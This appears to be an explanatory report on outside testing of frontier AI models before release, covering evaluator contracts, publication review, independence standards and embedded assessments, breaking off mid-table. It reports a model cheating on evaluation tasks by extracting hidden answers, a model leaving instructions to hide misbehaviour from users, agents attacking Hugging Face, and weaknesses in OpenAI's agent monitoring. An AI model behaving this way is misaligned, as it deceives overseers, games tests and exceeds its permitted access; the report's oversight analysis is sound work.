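# Incentives and misconduct in third-party testing of AI models before release

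## Who tests AI models before release, and what each side wants from it

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, releases it to the public. Testers give the model questions or simulated tasks and analyse its responses. Some tests measure ability in fields where a capable model could help someone do great harm, chiefly biology, chemistry and hacking. Others look for bad behaviour by the model itself, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and some examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. The results can lead a developer to add safeguards, test again or postpone a release, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, outside tests provide a snapshot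 of a system's abilities and weaknesses, but the science is too new for them to establish that it is safe.

### The testers

In-house teams do much of the testing. They generally have the fullest access to the model, and the company that pays them wants to sell it.

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or its safety practices. Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit campaigning for independent verification of AI companies, estimated to NPR that there are only a few dozen worldwide. Most are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much work a model can complete unaided, SecureBio tests models for knowledge of dangerous biology, and Apollo Research checks whether models deceive their developers. Commercial firms have also entered the field. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business of the consultancy Accenture,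 as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the developer with some of the access employees have.

Governments run their own testing institutes, notably the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. These institutes can bring national-security expertise that private organisations would struggle to match.

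Developers also invite individual experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, before the release of GPT-5, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then scored how much it would help a novice. Sometimes outsiders review the developer's tests instead of running their own. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it, and asked outside assessors to criticise the experiment. Few organisations beyond the large AI companies had the equipment to repeat it.

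### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement with OpenAI is the easiest to follow because OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, and METR and SecureBio have described their work on its models.

The two sides first agree on which risks the evaluator will examine, on which versions of the model, and for how long. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and specifies what evaluators must disclose about them. It states that 20 business days or more are often necessary. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, cut back its plans to fit, and later disclosed that it had received four.

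The evaluator then signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes whatever the evaluator learns about the company, the unreleased model and its outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator must therefore keep its findings about an unreleased model secret unless OpenAI agrees otherwise in writing. In one excerpt, the restriction ends after two years for everything except trade secrets, and it doesn't apply to non-commercial research on the public version of a model.

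The evaluator next gets access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. This is usually through an API, which lets the evaluator send queries to the model while it stays on the developer's computers. METR received the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers (METR, 2026). Evaluators ask for versions without safety training or filters to learn what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the filter on biological content turned off throughout.

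How much testers can find out depends on how much time they have. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. Manual probing takes one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming (organised attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) and studies with human participants can take several weeks, which is too long for a ten-day testing window.

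Testers also have to interpret results, sometimes heavily. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long skilled people take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the field, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

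The evaluator reports to the developer, which has a contractual right to read, and sometimes to approve, the report before it is published. This is called publication review. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusion as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under its published principles for model assessment, SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal from the public version but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable results.

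Finally, the developer releases the model with a system card, a document that describes how the model was tested and the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on work by the British institute and Apollo Research, and many more on OpenAI's own tests. The evaluator may also publish a separate report. SecureBio does this, where disclosure is appropriate, to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

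### What each side stands to gain and lose

A developer that opens its model to outsiders gains credibility that its own staff cannot supply, and sometimes a warning about something they missed. But a rival may launch while the tests run, and the developer exposes its secrets to the testers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the autumn 2026 negotiations who described a fear at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees that October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, and two of them publicly blamed the dismissals on their contacts with evaluators.

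An evaluator mainly wants early access to models, which it can get only if the developer invites it. Early access lets it influence a release while the developer can still make changes, and builds a reputation that attracts staff and donors. Money also matters. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator can lose its reputation for independence and its private test questions, which are of little use once a model has trained on them.

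Developers have more bargaining power than outside evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the assessing, who pays and what the public can read. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the developer can then turn to another or release the model without one. Even with goodwill on both sides, their interests conflict over what to disclose, because the technical detail that best explains a risk may also be the detail a competitor wants.

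### Free riding, scooping and breach of confidentiality

These pressures tempt both parties to take more from the arrangement than they put in. Free riding means benefiting from others' testing without doing or paying for a fair share of it. Scooping means publishing a result before the party that produced it, or a party that had agreed to publish it jointly, can do so. A breach of confidentiality means sharing or using information in a way that the agreement covering it forbids. Developers and evaluators can each do all three, as the hypothetical cases below illustrate.

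| | By the developer | By the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Free riding** | Leans on outside tests to vouch for its model while charities cover the testers' costs | Repackages the developer's in-house results as an independent finding after little testing of its own |
| **Scooping** | Prints an evaluator's result, with its own gloss, before the evaluator may publish | Publishes ahead of an agreed joint date |
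| **Breach of confidentiality** | Trains a model on test questions that the evaluator supplied on condition of secrecy | Tells a rival developer what it learned about an unreleased model |

Misconduct in this field means breaking a rule or a promise, whether a contract, a law, a standard the party has adopted or a public pledge. Much of the other behavior that looks bad is ordinary self-interest. A developer that offers an evaluator five days when the evaluators' own standard suggests twenty is bargaining hard, but it breaks no promise. If it agrees to five days and delivers four, it has fallen short of an agreement, though how much blame it deserves depends on why the day was lost. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. The decision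 worried people in Britain, but such testing is voluntary.

Free riding is the hardest of the three to classify as misconduct. A company can take far more than its share of the benefit without having promised to pay for it, so its conduct may be unfair without breaking any rule. Whether scooping is misconduct depends on what the parties agreed about timing. Breach of confidentiality is misconduct by definition because it breaks an agreement, so people argue about what happened and whether the agreement was reasonable.

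### From GPT-4 to the White House Accord

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. That year, seven leading companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. The White House recorded the pledge in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Britain founded its institute the same year, under the name AI Safety Institute.

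Government access became more formal in 2024. In August the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models before release, and the British and American institutes began to test models jointly. The terms on which private evaluators worked were mostly not public until November 2025, when OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts. In May 2026 the US government added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as CGTN (2026) reported, and in June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release.

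By then the limits of a short test on a nearly finished model were becoming clear. METR warned in June that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from a developer's monitoring, and that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not rule this out because the information needed to do so was in the developer's internal systems. During tests that summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems. In the best-known case, which METR later investigated, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

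On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. They would check whether Anthropic kept to its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training, so their work would go well beyond testing before release. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges, company computers and direct contact with employees, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "independent evaluators with employee-like access" the same day, as Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow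 down development*. Neither man had yet publicly announced terms agreed with any evaluator, and Altman's phrase doesn't specify exactly what access evaluators would get.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use. Each also agreed to have an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points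 out that it also carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish what their auditors find.

By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Safety researchers interviewed for WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the terms far narrower than Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

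## The developers' case for testing under their own contract and review

Developers cite concerns about competitors, attackers, and the quality of the testing as reasons to control what outside evaluators see and to read their reports before the public does. These concerns don't all justify the same amount of control.

### Why developers want control

Much of a developer's lead over its rivals is knowledge they could copy, such as how it trains its models and on what data. Evaluators may need some of this knowledge to judge a model's risks, and a person familiar with past dealings between the two sides told Reuters that this can lead to arguments and redactions. If an evaluator publishes a training method, a court can award the developer damages, but competitors will still know the method and it will no longer be legally protected as a trade secret. This is the best argument for letting developers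 review a report before publication instead of suing over it afterwards.

Evaluators could also leak secrets without publishing anything. There are few of them, and the same organisation may work with several competing developers, so someone could work inside one company and then inside its competitor a few months later. Anthropic and OpenAI feared this during the autumn 2026 negotiations. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters of two precautions under discussion: having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA reported that both had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that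 never left the building. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. The Reuters account describes no case of an evaluator carrying secrets to a competitor.

A stolen login to an unreleased model without safeguards would give a criminal a more dangerous tool than the public product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, therefore says assessors should show that they can handle sensitive access responsibly before they receive it. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models it intends to release, and it adds non-public information or versions with fewer safeguards when a test requires them.

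Publishing the details of how a safeguard fails would help attackers defeat it. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the two non-profits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though the non-profits had not verified the fixes. The security risk is a good reason to delay publication, but it mostly disappears once the developer has fixed the problem.

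Developers also worry that outside reports will be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators' methods vary in quality and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Small changes to the wording of a question, or to the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can change a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, but models now often work as agents that run software and carry out long tasks. An evaluator who tests such a model without its tools could wrongly report that it is harmless. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results.

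The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives this worry some support. The METR and Redwood researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. OpenAI's engineers could plausibly catch mistakes that outsiders would miss. But a developer can also cause errors by giving the evaluator incomplete records, and checking the draft for accuracy does little to fix those. Reuters reported that the researchers planned for two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

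The remaining concern is release schedules. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests takes considerable time and computing power, and that tests designed from scratch often do too. It also considers tests most useful when run on a version close to the one customers will get, which usually exists only shortly before launch. A developer that had to wait for every evaluator to finish would lose control of its launch date while its rivals carried on. Those rivals would also learn what the new model could do from any report published before launch, which is a reason to hold a report until release day but no longer.

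### When developers consider outside testing appropriate

The Forum's report describes what its member companies do or have considered doing, but does not set a standard. It treats outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, never a replacement. A company's own staff first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could, for example, substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

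The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways outsiders can contribute to this process. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. For example, if a company reports that a model narrowly missed the threshold for doing AI research on its own, an assessor might repeat just those tests. Outsiders can also use their own methods, including trying to break the safeguards. Finally, they can supply expertise the company lacks, such as a biologist's sense of which laboratory steps are hard for a novice.

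The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold, the developer relies on a new kind of safeguard, or the subject is highly specialised or classified. For models far from any threshold, a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough. Assessors should get only the information they need, and the developer should protect secrets such as its training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

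This is a reasonable way to ration scarce experts, but the in-house team usually decides how close a model is to a threshold. If the team underestimates the model, the developer may also conclude that the model needs little outside testing, which makes the original mistake less likely to be discovered. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some of the open-ended tests that outsiders usually do. It says little about publication, and lists procedures for sharing findings among the things that developers, assessors and policymakers still need to create.

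OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it published priorities and principles for outside assessments that cover training and internal use as well as release. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, wrote the document. Its central idea, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. A safety case has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to test whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception.

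The document names three other areas for outside work: safeguards, dangerous abilities and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that several assessments could run in parallel for weeks or months, far longer than the ten days or so that evaluators have often had. It lists principles including an agreed scope, transparent methods, competent and independent assessors, and responsible publication. Access should be proportionate and stay within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Constantin adds that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A right to request redactions is weaker than the power OpenAI had in the contracts it excerpted ten months earlier.

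### What OpenAI's contracts say

In November 2025, OpenAI published three passages to illustrate its agreements for pre-deployment testing. They seem to come from at least two kinds of contract, because two call the evaluator a "Supplier" while the third refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party". The differences affect what an evaluator can publish, but OpenAI did not specify which evaluators had signed which version.

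The supplier terms let an evaluator use its work non-commercially for research, teaching and academic publication. The evaluator must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's express prior written consent, and must submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure. The published terms don't specify the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse or a deadline for its answer. The evaluator either "retains" the right to use its work or gets it through a licence back from OpenAI, which suggests that under some agreements OpenAI owns what the evaluator produces.

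Technology companies typically bar the firms they work with from passing on what they learn about the business, but this definition of "Confidential Information" is broader. It includes the "Supplier Work Product", so the evaluator's own results are confidential even though OpenAI never disclosed them to it. It also includes the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator needs permission to tell readers how long it had or what OpenAI could remove from its report. There are exceptions for information that is already public, that the evaluator rightfully had beforehand, or that it rightfully received from someone else. OpenAI made some of the terms public by publishing the excerpts.

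A separate sentence makes "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with their outputs and any work the evaluator created or discovered by using them. These are models, including versions and snapshots, that OpenAI has not released to the general public "at the time of Supplier's proposed publication date". The restriction therefore depends on the model's status on that date rather than at the time of testing. For example, an evaluator might test an unreleased model in March and propose to publish a report in April. If OpenAI releases the model in the meantime, this restriction no longer applies to the released version. The restriction continues if the launch is delayed, and it never ends under this clause if OpenAI only ever uses the model internally. Snapshots count separately, so results from an earlier checkpoint or a copy without safeguards remain confidential even after the finished product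 launches.

The researcher terms are looser. Their two-year limit runs separately for each piece of information, from the date of its disclosure, but a trade secret stays protected for as long as it remains one. A finding that a model lies to its users would be hard to describe as a trade secret after two years, but the training method that caused the lying might still be one. Non-commercial research on the public version is exempt from approval, but the exemption explicitly excludes results from any other version. If a law or court order compels disclosure, the researcher must try to limit it and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

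### The day before release and the day after

Suppose an evaluator tests two versions of a model that OpenAI plans to release. One is the version customers will get, which falsely reports finishing its work in 8 of 100 tasks. The other has no safeguards and gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. The evaluator had five days for the tests and wants to tell readers so.

| What the evaluator wants to publish | Monday | Wednesday, supplier terms | Wednesday, researcher terms |
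|---|---|---|---|
| The released version made false reports in 8 of 100 tasks | Needs written approval | Still needs written approval | May publish in non-commercial research |
| The version without safeguards gave useful advice on a virus | Needs written approval | Still needs written approval | Needs written approval for two years, or longer if a trade secret is involved |
| The contract allowed five days for testing | Needs consent under the supplier terms; the researcher excerpt doesn't settle it | Needs consent | The excerpt doesn't settle it |

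After release, the model is no longer one of the "Non-Public Models" defined in the supplier terms, but the result is still the evaluator's work product, and the publication clause still requires approval. If OpenAI prints the 8 per cent figure in its system card, the figure is no longer confidential, although a paper built on the evaluator's work would still have to go through review.

The evaluator could also open an ordinary account on Wednesday and run the first test again, but customers would already be using the model by then. The researcher terms clearly allow it to publish that result in non-commercial research. The supplier terms probably do too, if the new test is separate from the engagement, but the excerpts do not define "Supplier Work Product". The evaluator could not repeat the virus test this way, because the version without safeguards was never on sale.

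### Whether newer terms have replaced these

The terms have become less strict for some work, but not steadily. Those for the monitoring review of July and August 2026 were in one respect stricter than for earlier evaluations. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so, CNA reported. The two organisations expected more transparency in future.

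In October, OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms until they had learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. But Reuters also saw a type of contract, already in use between AI companies and some evaluators, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent.

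Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce has editorial control and OpenAI may request redactions, but Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The new terms therefore keep the old distinction between released and unreleased models. They apply to embedded work and don't withdraw the 2025 clauses from ordinary pre-deployment tests, so an evaluator testing a model for a few days through an API may still be working under those clauses.

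### Should the party under test approve the report?

The main objection is that a company with a product to sell can decide what the public learns about the product's dangers. Mother Jones makes this argument about the November pilots. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to, and the magazine argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what outsiders examine. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

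OpenAI replies that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. It also points to reports that evaluators published after its review, including METR's and the security firm Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on the earlier o1. When outsiders reviewed its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI changed parts of the experiment on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Evaluators have continued to publish critical reports since then, including METR's post on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face attack, and their summary of the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

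This record is good evidence that OpenAI does not simply block unfavourable findings, though it can't show what evaluators left out or never submitted. The reply is a weaker defence of the contract itself, because OpenAI says the review covers only confidentiality and accuracy, but the supplier clause contains no such limit. Evaluators therefore have to rely on the company's restraint.

The Hugging Face report also suggests that developers can influence a text without using a veto. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and said that apart from the redactions they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected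 how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Changing emphasis and tone goes beyond checking for secrets and factual mistakes, even if the changes improved the report.

Narrower rights would meet most of the developers' concerns. A developer could remove trade secrets, delay details of a weakness until it has fixed it, publish a correction next to a claim it disputes, and hold a report until launch, all without the right to approve the whole text. The developers' best answer is that outsiders can't always recognise a secret, and that a conclusion may reveal one even after the evidence for it has been removed. If a tester reported that a particular training technique made a model deceptive, for example, competitors would learn that the developer uses the technique. Someone then has to weigh the secret against the public's interest in the finding, and under the supplier terms OpenAI makes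 that decision.

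## The evaluators' case for accepting limits and publishing them

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce (a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave) have agreed to work at developers that hold some information back. They accept this if they keep editorial control over their conclusions and can tell readers what the developer refused to show them or removed from the text. If they refused to work under these limits, they would usually see less. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that were new to the company. An outsider who could only query a model through an API could not have tested that system.

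### What publishing the limits achieves

Meta-transparency is an evaluator's right to tell the public under what conditions it worked, even where it cannot publish the evidence. Transluce negotiated a fairly full version of this right for its pilot at OpenAI. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to hand over the transcripts of one test for deception, readers would know to put less trust in Transluce's conclusions about that test, and OpenAI would have to explain the refusal or remain under suspicion.

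Some agreements give evaluators much less of this right than others. METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions after their summer pilot, but Transluce can disclose OpenAI's restrictions if they meaningfully affected its conclusions. According to Reuters, METR's October agreement with Anthropic goes further and lets METR publicly dispute a particular redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

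When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope. METR also tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see.

A harder case came on 5 November, when METR reported on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. After about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with employees, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,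 defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

That is a respectable reason, and both sides were open about the redactions, but the public still had to take the estimate largely on trust. Meta-transparency lets readers know how much of a conclusion they can't verify, but it doesn't help them verify it.

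### AEF-1 and its gaps

An evaluator that discloses its working conditions needs a standard to judge them against. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025 to provide one. According to METR (2025), it covers independence, access and transparency. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR employees contributed to the standard's text.

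The independence rules cover evaluators' ties to AI companies. They include an employment check and require evaluators to disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company being tested. An evaluator owned by a rival would have a reason to make the model look worse than it is.

On access, AEF-1 covers what an evaluator needs to do the work properly, including the 20 or more business days that an evaluation often requires.

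The transparency rules cover what the evaluator must tell readers about the engagement. SecureBio provided this kind of information when it disclosed that it lost a day of testing on Astra. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

The independence rules have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check misses people who recently left the developer, once consulted for it, or have a pending job offer from it. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman also finds the rules too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and objects that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

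To show how these gaps could combine, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity pays for the evaluations. While the brother is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but people do move between AI companies and evaluation groups. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the head of Guidelight, one of the forum's twelve member organisations, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

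A longer questionnaire would close most of these gaps, but it would not address Bak-Coleman's remaining objection that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the developer now. Declaring interests doesn't remove that motive while developers choose their own evaluators, but METR discloses it, which at least lets readers take it into account.

Some of the evaluators' own rules are stricter than AEF-1. METR relies on donations but cannot accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company, refuses work that would misrepresent its research, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical.

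In September 2026, six days after the promises by Amodei and Altman, the AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people had signed when it appeared. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They say no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. The condition on ownership goes further than AEF-1, which required only disclosure of a competitor's ownership. The signatories also want each developer to take in several organisations with different expertise, and to let them publish where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.

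The letter is not binding, and Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, is hard to reconcile with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access or reporting.

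### Apollo's argument for working inside the developer

Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Tests on a finished model are poorly suited to finding it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showing that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so good behaviour in a final test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during its training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. An evaluator who examined only the final checkpoint might never learn of this, or of what in the training had encouraged it.

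Apollo Research therefore proposes that outsiders assess the training run itself. They would examine checkpoints from different stages, records of what the model did when it attempted its training tasks, the signals that rewarded or penalised it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research says, for example, that a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down may have been trained to do well on that test, and that only someone with access to the training data can tell.

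Outsiders could carry out such an assessment in full or verify the developer's own safety claims. The pilot at OpenAI takes the second course. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, all about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
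- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

The last claim is important because if models could conceal their reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use would show only that nobody had caught them misbehaving.

Testing specific claims has practical advantages. A team of six can't examine everything at a company of OpenAI's size, and a written claim gives it something definite to disprove. If the claim fails, OpenAI can't easily deny having relied on it. But someone has to choose the claims, and according to UA.News, Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims, to specific models and to set periods. If the team noticed something alarming on a different subject, these terms would give it no right to investigate.

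Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and other institutions, would give evaluators wider scope. Their paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, defines an embedded assessment as one that gives outsiders access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. They think the first assessments should cover how a developer monitors and restricts its internal AI agents and whether its models behave as intended. These are hard to judge from documents that a company can share with outsiders. They think later assessments should be broader and uncover problems that nobody thought to ask about.

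Charnock and colleagues address seven design questions, including scope, timing and how to handle disagreements between evaluators and developers, and their recommendations are demanding. Evaluators should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer should give them any further information they request or a specific reason for refusing. It may redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators should indicate whether a redaction matters to their conclusions. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to its board or a similar body and, as a last resort, to a government.

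They also take the developers' fears seriously, since evaluators on site may come across secrets by accident. Their remedies include supervision, separate working areas, limits on what evaluators can take away, vetting, and cooling-off periods before an evaluator can work for a rival. They argue that working on site also improves security, because the developer can keep its most sensitive systems on its own premises.

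### The agreements of autumn 2026

Five arrangements followed the September promises, one at Anthropic and four at OpenAI. The terms in the table come from Transluce's post and, for the other announcements, from Reuters, Mowshowitz, NPR, UA.News and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's payment policy is its own. A dash marks a term that none of these sources gives.

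| | METR at Anthropic (October) | Apollo at OpenAI (November) | METR at OpenAI (November) | Transluce at OpenAI (November) | Goodfire at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length and team** | Six people; length — | Six people for four months | — | Six weeks from early December; team size — | — |
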